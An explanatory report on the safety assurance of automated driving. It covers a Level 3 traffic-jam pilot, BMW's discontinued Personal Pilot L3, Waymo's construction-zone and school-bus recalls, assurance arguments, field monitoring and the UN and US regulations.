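After an unplanned event, such as a fog bank, the car is allowed to slow down during the ten seconds, though normally not to a standstill. If the pilot brakes gently at 2 m/s² from 60 to 30 km/h as soon as it makes the request, it needs 109 metres instead of 201. At 30 km/h it can also stop for a person within about 10 metres instead of 31.5, and this shorter stopping distance partly makes up for a detector that works badly in the rain.

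#### Whether the driver is there

The system must check continuously that the driver can take over. It needs two separate signs from the last 30 seconds, such as blinking and a deliberate head movement. Without them, it warns the driver, and if the warning continues for 15 seconds, it must request a takeover. A driver who falls asleep just after giving both signs could therefore be asleep for 55 seconds, or more than 900 metres at 60 km/h, before the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre. This hardly matters in good conditions, because the car is driving anyway, but if it reaches a construction site during that time, nobody is ready to take over.

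When the car requests a takeover, it also has to switch off any film or game on its own displays. After the handover, it must not switch itself to an assistance mode that keeps steering or controlling the speed, because this could leave the driver unsure who is driving.

#### The risk of the exit

Every excluded condition adds occasions when the vehicle leaves the conditions in which the function may run. It can then have to stop in a motorway lane, which is dangerous. In the worked example, excluding wet, unlit nights prevents 187 misses per 100,000 encounters. If there is one encounter per 100,000 hours and a quarter of all misses lead to a severe or fatal injury, the exclusion prevents about 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ such injuries per hour.

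Suppose the exclusion leads to one additional takeover request every 25 hours. If the driver ignores it, the car stops in its lane. One such stop in 50 causes a rear-end collision, and one of these collisions in 100 causes a severe injury, which gives one severe injury per 5,000 stops. One ignored request in about 43,000 hours would cancel the saving, so the exclusion is worthwhile only if drivers ignore fewer than one in about 1,700 requests.

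These figures are invented and may well exaggerate the danger of a stop in a slow queue. But engineers who recompute the risk without the exits will overstate the benefit of every exclusion. In an example by Werling and colleagues, the risk assessment treats frequent minimal risk manoeuvres as relevant to safety, and a dedicated team analyses all of them around the clock.

### BMW's Personal Pilot L3

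On the scale of the engineering association SAE International, a car at Level 2 steers and brakes while the driver supervises and remains responsible. At Level 3, the driver may look away but has to take over on request. BMW used the framework by Werling and colleagues for Personal Pilot L3, a Level 3 traffic-jam system that went on sale in the 7 Series in March 2024.

The framework's product definition is only an illustration. BMW Group's *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* and a later BMWBlog report give the real limits.

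| Condition | Illustrative definition in the framework | The product BMW sold |
|---|---|---|
| Road | German motorways | Motorways with separated carriageways, in Germany only |
| Speed | Traffic jams up to 60 km/h | Up to 60 km/h |
| Darkness | Permitted, as are tunnels | Permitted |
| Rain | Excluded | Excluded |
| Construction sites | Excluded, including the approach | Excluded |
| Cold | Not mentioned | Wintry conditions below 3 °C excluded |
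| Toll plazas | Not mentioned | Excluded |
| No response from the driver | Controlled stop in the lane | Controlled standstill |

The temperature limit is a detectable substitute for ice on the road. A car can hardly measure whether the road ahead is icy, but every modern car has a thermometer. However, such a limit can also rule out cold days when the road is dry. To locate the car, BMW combined a precise, regularly updated map with satellite positioning and sensors on all sides.

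The illustrative system's speed limit also forces it to hand over whenever the jam clears, so even in perfect weather nearly every use ends with a takeover request. The car can still drive safely when it makes that request, though.

#### From 60 to 130 km/h

The regulation itself was widened in steps. The original version, which GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* dates to 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. Since January 2023 the maximum has been 130 km/h, but a system may exceed 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during a minimal risk manoeuvre. This would let it reach the hard shoulder instead of stopping in fast traffic. The manufacturer must also base the declared top speed on the sensors' forward detection range.

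At speeds up to 60 km/h, the United Nations regulation requires the car to avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at no more than 5 km/h. At higher speeds, it requires only "strategies to reduce the potential for a collision". With the pilot's reaction time and brakes, a car needs 127 metres to stop from 130 km/h, four times as far as from 60 km/h, so a detector that reports people at 40 metres would be of little use at 130 km/h.

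The person who steps out between two lorries is not in plain view, so the specific rule does not apply, even at 60 km/h. For such cases, the regulation's general standard requires the system to reduce the risk at least as well as a competent and careful human driver could. Engineers still have to decide what speed beside standing lorries meets that standard.

#### What became of Level 3

BMW has dropped the system from the revised 7 Series of 2026. Its head of development, Joachim Post, said demand was too low for the company to make a profit. According to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, Mercedes's Drive Pilot had been on sale since 2022 and approved for 95 km/h since the end of 2024, but Mercedes had already removed it from the revised S-Class for lack of interest. Stellantis had shelved its programme in 2025.

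S&P Global (2026) attributes these withdrawals to several causes. The manufacturer is liable while a Level 3 system drives, the sensors and computers are expensive, and only a few countries, among them Germany, Croatia and the Czech Republic, have put the UN regulation into national law. The narrow domain was also a cause. Customers paid about €6,000 to €7,000 for systems that worked only in good weather on approved German motorways and regularly switched themselves off.

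Exclusions that are each reasonable can together make a function unavailable much of the time. Suppose rain rules out 12% of the time that drivers spend in jams, cold 15% and construction sites 20%, independently of one another. The function is then available for 0.88 × 0.85 × 0.80, or about 60%, of that time. It will also be unavailable on many winter mornings, when commuters may want it most.

Loss of availability also led Werling and colleagues to reject a lower top speed in their blocked-lane example. They argue that automated driving can improve road safety only if people use it. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) also concludes that the domain and the price kept the option a novelty. It adds that BMW's handover problem was "managed rather than solved", which suggests that low demand was not the only reason for the withdrawal.

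The successors to the Level 3 systems are Level 2 systems, which work in a wider range of conditions but rely on an attentive driver. BMW's, for example, supports hands-free motorway driving at up to 130 km/h. Whether this is safer than a Level 3 system restricted to a narrow domain depends on how well the car checks the driver's attention.

Several manufacturers still plan to offer Level 3 systems. Mercedes is working on one for speeds up to 81 mph (130 km/h), according to WardsAuto. Walford (2026) reports in *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ* that General Motors intends to introduce an eyes-off system in that model. Volkswagen is testing Level 3 on public roads in Hefei, China, and aims to have the technology ready in 2027. However, its permit does not allow it to sell such cars, as Lambert (2026) notes in *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving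 test permit in China, eyes 2027*.

### Waymo and the closed freeway lanes

A driverless car must recognise the edge of its operating domain and leave by itself. Waymo's robotaxis failed to do this in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area in April and May 2026. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports more than a dozen incidents in which they drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones, or drove into freeway lanes where work was under way.

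Waymo recalled 3,871 driving systems in June. NHTSA (2026) describes the defect as software that may let the vehicle enter a closed construction zone "and continue driving at speed". The wording covers both a failure to recognise the zone's boundary and a failure to recognise the zone once inside it. The second failure is worse for workers, because a car that notices the cones, machinery and people can at least slow down.

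The remedy in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) addresses both failures with software to avoid entering construction zones and to detect when the car is inside one, along with additional operating procedures. For the closures that had been planned in advance, a current list from the road authorities could be another safeguard, since it does not depend on a camera reading a sign. It would not help with lanes that a crew had only just closed.

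Waymo restricted freeway driving until the new software was ready. Its cars could not reliably detect the edge of a construction zone, so Waymo replaced that limit with a much coarser one, the freeway itself, which the cars could identify from their maps. As a result, passengers also lost access to freeways without roadworks.

Waymo began updating the software on 16 June and returning to the freeways on 25 June, according to an updated NHTSA report (2026). Nine days is too short a time to show on the road that such a repair works. A dozen incidents in two months is about one every five days. To show with 95% confidence that the rate has fallen to a tenth of that, the fleet would have to drive as much on freeways each day as before for about 150 days without an incident. Waymo must therefore have based its decision to return mainly on other evidence, such as simulation or tests on closed roads.

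The problem came back within those 150 days. On 20 November, *Waymo Has Just Stopped All Freeway Operations In The U.S* (Anderson, 2026) reported that Waymo had paused freeway driving nationwide because its cars had trouble with construction zones and emergency vehicles. A day later, *Waymo recalls robotaxis after they drove into closed freeway lanes* (Chen, 2026) reported a further recall. By then the California Department of Motor Vehicles had banned Waymo from the state's freeways, so the coarse limit was back in force, this time by the regulator's order.

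## Deciding on release and checking the decision in the field

Waymo's return to the freeways in June 2026 was a release decision that stood for about five months. The makers of the traffic-jam pilot face the same kind of decision after testing. Their evidence will have gaps, so they have to explain why they consider the pilot safe enough, look for reasons they might be wrong, and keep checking after customers start to drive the car.

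### The assurance argument

An assurance argument divides the claim that a function is acceptably safe into smaller claims until there is evidence for each of them. In *Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning*, Burton and Herd put the safety contract at the top and five claims beneath it. For the pilot, the five claims might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence for the pilot | A remaining doubt |
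|---|---|---|
| The requirements are complete and consistent | Hazard analysis, description of the domain, limit of 2 missed reactions in 1,000 | Nobody listed salt on the windscreen |
| The data are sufficient | Traces from requirements to images, label checks | Few images show people in blankets |
| The design can meet the requirements | Monitors, a radar that can brake on its own | Camera and radar may miss the same person |
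| Tests confirm the performance | 1,497 staged encounters without a miss | A dummy on a rail does not move like a person |
| The manufacturer can deal with problems that emerge in use | Fleet recordings, updates, authority to restrict the function | A missed person may leave no trace in the recordings |

The claim about design also covers the car's computer. Developers may prune a network or reduce its numerical precision to fit the car's chip, so results from a workstation may not apply to the version customers get.

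Burton and Herd look for doubt in a claim's context, evidence and inference, following a method that Hawkins and colleagues published in 2011. The *context* is what the claim takes for granted, the *evidence* is what supports it, and the *inference* is the step from the evidence to the claim. In the claim about tests, the context includes the assumption that the brakes achieve 6 m/s², which worn tyres may prevent. The evidence is reliable only if staff recorded each dummy's distance correctly. The inference assumes that results with dummies also hold for people. Another thousand staged encounters would settle none of these doubts, so the method requires a separate *confidence argument* for each of the three. This argument sets out the grounds for the assertion, the remaining doubts and the reasons they are tolerable.

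### Four levels of uncertainty

Some of these doubts can be expressed as numbers and others cannot. Burton and Herd separate them with the four lowest levels of Dow's scale:

| Level | What is uncertain | Example from the pilot | What engineers can give |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | An outcome that varies by chance | How many people the fleet will meet next month | A variance |
| 2 | An estimate from the available data | The miss rate after 1,497 encounters | A confidence interval |
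| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and relevant | Whether the dummies represent real people | A subjective probability, or an opinion in Subjective Logic |
| 4 | How the situation works at all | Whether some unlisted condition blinds camera and radar together | A ranking or a qualitative judgement |

Ordinary statistics work at levels 1 and 2. At level 3, engineers can give a figure, such as 99.5% trust in the test data, but that figure is a judgement. At level 4, they can at most say that they understand one part of the problem less well than another.

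Burton and Herd also grade the severity of the uncertainty at each level. It is *mild* if there is enough information for a precise judgement and *severe* if there is only enough for a partial one. The grade beyond severe is ignorance. They have high confidence in an argument only if its uncertainty is mild at all four levels.

#### Two claims about recognising pedestrians

Burton and Herd apply the scale to a network that recognises pedestrians. One of their claims is that the engineers have defined the input space well enough. The evidence for this claim is weak because nobody can fully describe what a pedestrian is. The description can only be qualitative, so the doubt reaches level 4. The remedies are the same as for unfamiliar-input detectors. For the pilot, they could include radar-triggered braking for any solid object, roads with a central barrier, and recordings from the fleet. These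 measures make the car's safety depend less on the definition, but they don't quantify the doubt as a percentage.

Another claim is that the requirements derived for the network are complete and consistent. Its weak point is the inference from "the network has these properties" to "the network is safe", and the doubt is at level 3. The pilot's detector could meet its requirements on recall, position error and darkened images and still miss people in blankets, because none of the three properties concerns clothing. Burton and Herd recommend a systematic safety analysis based on test results. More testing does help with this claim, provided someone studies the failures and adds the missing property.

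### Arguments against release

A team that has worked on a car for years tends to look for evidence that it is ready. *Assurance 2.0*, a method developed by Bloomfield and Rushby, requires the team to include objections in its argument. The team writes each objection, called a *defeater*, next to the claim it challenges, and must either refute it or explicitly accept it as a remaining risk. The aim is *indefeasible confidence*, meaning that no credible new information would overturn the judgement.

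Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, describe the five kinds of step that such an argument may contain. All five occur in the pilot's argument:

1. *Concretion* turns "the pilot is acceptably safe" into "at most 5 × 10⁻⁸ severe or fatal injuries per hour".
2. *Decomposition* divides this budget among the hazards.
3. *Calculation* derives the limit of 2 missed reactions in 1,000 encounters.
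4. *Substitution* replaces "reports people in time" with "reports dummies in time".
5. *Evidence incorporation* adds the results of the 1,497 encounters.

To justify the substitution, the engineers need a *side claim* that the dummies are at least as hard to detect as people. A possible defeater is that the dummies stand upright, whereas people beside a broken-down car often crouch. The engineers can try to refute the defeater by staging encounters with crouching dummies. If they instead accept it as a remaining risk, they have to estimate its size. If 2% of people crouch and the detector misses one in ten of them, these misses alone amount to 2 in 1,000 people, which is the whole limit.

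Chen and colleagues, of the University of Warwick and the driving-software company Wayve, add a scheme for finding claims and defeaters. It divides a project into requirements, verification and the time after deployment, and examines each phase for six factors borrowed from manufacturing: people, machines, methods, materials, measurement and environment. These headings make it harder to forget a whole phase, such as what happens after an update. Chen and colleagues present the scheme as a way to identify a complete set of safety arguments, which is too optimistic, because an engineer can consider "environment" without thinking of salt on the windscreen.

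### A single figure for confidence

Some researchers want to combine the confidence in all the claims into one number that a manufacturer could compare with a threshold. Burton and Herd object that every such method needs confidence values for the individual claims, and that these values are uncertain and subjective.

The rule for combining confidence in the claims also matters. If the engineers are 95% confident in each of the pilot's five claims and the doubts are independent, their confidence that all five hold is 0.95⁵, or 77%. If all the doubts have the same cause, it may be 95%. In the worst case, it is 75%. Four certain claims and one weak one could also give a total of 77%, but would call for a different response.

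Another method measures confidence by the share of known objections that the team has refuted, such as 8 out of 10. The same team would have scored 8 out of 8 if it had stopped looking for objections after finding the eight it could refute. Chen and colleagues list measuring confidence among the unsolved problems of Assurance 2.0. Until someone solves it, such figures are more useful for finding the weakest claim than for deciding on release.

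### Questions for the manufacturer and the verdict

Before the decision, an independent assessor should ask the manufacturer at least the following:

- Which assumptions would overturn the safety claim if they were false, and how will the manufacturer notice that one of them is false?
- Which results come from the exact software and hardware that customers will get?
- Who wrote the objections, and did that person have any stake in the release date?
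- Which known weaknesses of the detector does the rest of the car have to compensate for, and who has tested that it does?
- What observation after release would lead the manufacturer to restrict or withdraw the function, who can order this, and how quickly would it take effect?

A manufacturer that cannot answer the last question isn't ready to release anything, however good its test results are.

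*Release*, one of three possible verdicts, requires support for every claim throughout the operational design domain. The pilot would not qualify, because its detector misses 10 people in 1,000 at night.

*Restricted release* suits a weakness that the car can avoid. By day, the detector misses 1 person in 1,000, and a test of 8,480 daytime encounters with 10 misses would support the limit. The pilot could go on sale for daytime use, with its speed capped at about 35 km/h beside standing lorries.

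*Redesign* is necessary if no restriction can separate the dangerous cases from the others, for instance if most of the misses involved people in blankets. The engineers would then need more training data or another sensor.

### Shadow mode

After releasing the detector for daytime use, the engineers can use *shadow mode* to prepare for night driving. The detector runs in customers' cars at night and records its outputs while the driver controls the car, so its errors don't endanger anyone.

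Shadow mode cannot replace staged encounters, because people on the carriageway are too rare. A fleet of 10,000 cars that each spend 400 hours a year in traffic jams drives 4 million such hours. If it meets one person on the carriageway per 100,000 hours, it has 40 encounters a year. If three in ten of these happen at night, the fleet has 12 night-time encounters a year and would need about 125 years to collect 1,497.

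It is much better suited to checking the rate of unnecessary braking. To support the limit of one unnecessary emergency stop in 200,000 hours with 95% confidence, the engineers need about 600,000 hours without one. The whole fleet would accumulate those hours in 55 days if it ran the detector in all its traffic-jam driving.

The cars cannot store or send every image, so something has to trigger a recording. If the detector misses a person, nothing is recorded and the miss goes unnoticed unless there is another sign, such as hard braking by the driver, a radar echo or a detection by a different version of the detector.

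Shadow mode also works better for a detector than for a planner, because the images a detector receives hardly depend on its own output. But if a planner would have braked at 60 metres and the driver brakes at 30, the recording no longer shows the situation the planner would have created, so engineers have to simulate it.

### What to record in the field

A detector exactly at the limit would cause one missed reaction in 50 million hours, or one every 12.5 years in this fleet. Counting missed reactions would reveal a moderate problem far too late. The engineers therefore need indicators that change sooner, each connected to an assumption in the argument:

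| Indicator | Assumption it tests | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| People met on the carriageway | One per 100,000 hours | Clearly more than 40 a year |
| Distance at the first report | At least 40 metres | A growing share of later reports |
| Objects that the radar reports and the camera does not | Camera misses are rare and unrelated | Clusters in one place, kind of weather or type of clothing |
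| Unnecessary emergency stops | One in 200,000 hours | Clearly more than 20 a year |
| Unanswered takeover requests | Drivers nearly always respond | More than the argument assumed |

The first indicator can undermine the release even if the detector never misses anyone. If the fleet meets 60 people in a year instead of 40, chance is an unlikely explanation, because the assumed rate would produce a count that high only about once in 500 years. At this higher rate of one encounter per 67,000 hours, the limit falls from 2 to 1.3 missed reactions in 1,000. A detector with 1.9 missed reactions in 1,000 would have passed before the release but would fail now, although its performance has not changed.

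#### From a recording to a repair

Suppose a car records a man pushing a broken-down motorcycle along the lane, and the detector does not detect him until he is 22 metres away. The engineers apply the sorting questions and find that the requirement covers him, since he is a person in plain view. In the training data, however, annotators drew one box around a person and the motorcycle they were pushing, and labelled it "motorcycle". The labelling guideline does not mention this case, so the engineers trace the failure to the specification. The team has to change the guideline, relabel the training and test images, and retrain the detector.

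If the guideline had been clear, the engineers would have traced the problem in the recording to the data or the model instead. In each case they also have to correct the assurance argument, because one of its claims turned out to be false.

A repair can take months, and restricting the function is usually quicker. Waymo restricted its function because the software could drive into standing water on faster roads. According to a recall notice from NHTSA (2026), the company tightened its weather limits and updated its maps by 20 April 2026 while still developing the final remedy.

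In Burton and Herd's scheme, field observations can also increase confidence and justify looser restrictions, but only after engineers repeat the assurance process for the wider domain.

### Updates that make something else worse

Burton and Herd require evidence that an update which improves one property does not unacceptably degrade another. Comparing the total number of misses is not enough to show this. Suppose the old version of the detector misses 6 people in 3,000 recorded encounters and the new version misses 4. The new version finds five of the six people the old one missed, but misses three the old one found. If all three are wearing high-visibility jackets, the update has probably made the detector worse at finding breakdown mechanics, who are among the people most likely to be on a motorway.

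To show with 95% confidence that the update fails on at most 1 in 100 people in such jackets whom the old version handled correctly, the engineers need to test it on 299 such encounters without a failure. Few teams could do this for every group and every update, but they can at least keep a library of past failures and difficult cases that each new version has to pass.

Small losses can also add up. If each monthly update is allowed to add 0.1 misses per 1,000 over the previous version, a detector that starts at 1.0 can exceed the limit of 2 after eleven updates. Engineers should therefore compare each version with a fixed reference as well as with its predecessor.

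Tests on recorded camera images cover only the detector. An improved component can still cause harm if another part of the software reacts badly to its new output, so the tests have to include the whole driving system.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, and wait until the signals end. From September 2025, some of Waymo's robotaxis stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo explains the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

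The software had long contained a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. In mid-September, Waymo widely deployed a release that changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the system sometimes determined that the waiting car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car moved off.

| Date | Event |
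|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case: a car slows to 5 mph for a bus, then continues |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after a media report from Atlanta |
| 30 October | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal release schedule |
| 5 to 17 November | The fix reaches all 3,067 vehicles |
| 10 December | Waymo files the recall |
| 12 January 2026 | Another robotaxi passes a school bus in Austin |
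| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens query RQ26006 into whether the fix was adequate |

The cause Waymo describes is mainly a specification gap. Avoiding obstruction and waiting for a school bus are both sensible requirements, but the software prioritized the wrong one. The fix changed that order. Waymo's account doesn't establish whether the new predictions were also less accurate, which would add a performance gap. A test of the prediction software alone could have missed the problem, because the harm came from an older feature that used the predictions.

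#### Whether to keep driving

Waymo found the first case through its own field monitoring, but the fix did not reach every car until 56 days after that case. *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (Austin ISD, 2025), a letter of 20 November from the Austin school district, reports 19 illegal passes since the start of the school year. In one of them, a student was still in the road. The district demanded that Waymo stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 in the morning and from 3 to 7 in the afternoon until it had solved the problem.

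Five of the 19 passes came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place. That assurance came too early, because Waymo was still installing the fix until 17 November. For the same reason, the five passes don't prove that the fix failed. Topka, who heads NHTSA's defects office, asked Waymo on 24 November whether it had stopped or planned to stop driving at those times. Waymo considered its software changes sufficient and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

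Waymo had little road evidence for that confidence. The district's count averaged 1.5 passes a week. At that rate, two school weeks without a pass would show some improvement at 95% confidence, but showing a tenfold improvement would take 20 school weeks without one. Waymo announced the recall less than three weeks after completing the fix. Pausing during school hours would have meant losing about eight hours of service a day, but it would have protected the students while Waymo collected more evidence from simulation and closed tracks.

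FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall* reports that Waymo also said the November updates had made its cars better than human drivers in this respect. School Bus Fleet, a trade magazine, reports thousands of violations in Austin that school year, the vast majority by human drivers. But there are far more human drivers than robotaxis, so a fair comparison needs the number of violations per encounter with a stopped bus.

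#### A different failure after the fix

On 12 January, a robotaxi stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes this sequence but does not yet give a probable cause.

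The cause given in the recall does not explain this case, because the car detected that it was uncertain and the fallback gave the wrong answer. If Waymo's design let one mistaken reply override visible signals, its specification has a gap, however good the detector is. The assurance argument should also include the assistant's error rate, just as it would include a sensor's miss rate.

The Atlanta case may have had a third cause. *Feds ask Waymo about robotaxis repeatedly passing school buses in Austin* includes Waymo's explanation that the car could not see the lights or the stop sign from its position. That would be a limit of perception, unless the engineers should have required the car to wait for any stopped school bus whose signals it could not see.

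#### What "a majority" means

The query of November 2026 covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA identified happened after Waymo completed the fix, and that the agency will examine their causes. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post based on the filing, adds that NHTSA keeps the total number confidential.

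Outsiders can't tell how well the fix worked without the number and dates of the incidents. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the eight weeks before 17 November 2025 and 30 afterwards. If the 30 were spread over the following 50 weeks, the rate fell from 2.5 to 0.6 a week. If they all happened by the end of February, the rate was still 2 a week. A proper comparison would also have to allow for school holidays and miles driven.

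Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", a statement that St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, also reports. However, citations are a poor measure of incidents; the first case in Waymo's own recall report, for example, did not lead to one.

The public evidence therefore supports the view that a specification gap caused the recalled behaviour. It is not enough to show whether the later incidents came from the same gap, perception, remote assistance or a mixture of these. A query also does not establish that the remedy failed.

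### Legal duties after release

The traffic-jam pilot would come under UN Regulation No. 157, which requires manufacturers to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones to the approval authority. The EU's type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles, Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, also require in-service reporting.

On 24 June 2026, the UN adopted a broader regulation on automated driving, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists as No. 185. It requires a safety case, credible testing, and continuous monitoring and reporting in service (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The manufacturer's safety management system must cover the whole life of the driving system and pass an audit (UN News, 2026).

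These duties do not apply until the regulation takes effect in January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). Under the procedure quoted by the United Nations (2026), it will bind only those parties to the underlying agreement that have not opted out. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS IWG* lists the drafters' planned further work, which includes amending or improving the requirements for in-service monitoring and safety cases. It also lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first version leaves out, and the January case in Austin shows why leaving it out matters.

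The UN also has a parallel draft global technical regulation, which would take effect in a country only through that country's own law. It would likewise require a safety case and monitoring after deployment, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The US government asked for public comments on the draft in NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

For now, US manufacturers need no federal approval to release an automated car that meets the existing vehicle standards. They must recall vehicles that have a safety defect and report certain crashes under a 2021 NHTSA order. When a Waymo car struck a child who ran out from behind a double-parked SUV in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, the company told NHTSA (2026) the same day and filed the required report five days later. Critics quoted by School Bus Fleet argue that a recent loosening of the reporting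 rules reduces accountability, while Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy defends it as more efficient.

The crash-reporting order does not cover a robotaxi that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA opened its first school-bus investigation because of a media report. It reasoned in *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) that a fleet driving about two million miles a week had probably had similar incidents before. In Austin, cameras on the buses recorded the violations. If the pilot narrowly missed a person on a motorway, there would be no such camera nearby, and the authorities would depend on what the manufacturer chose to record and report.
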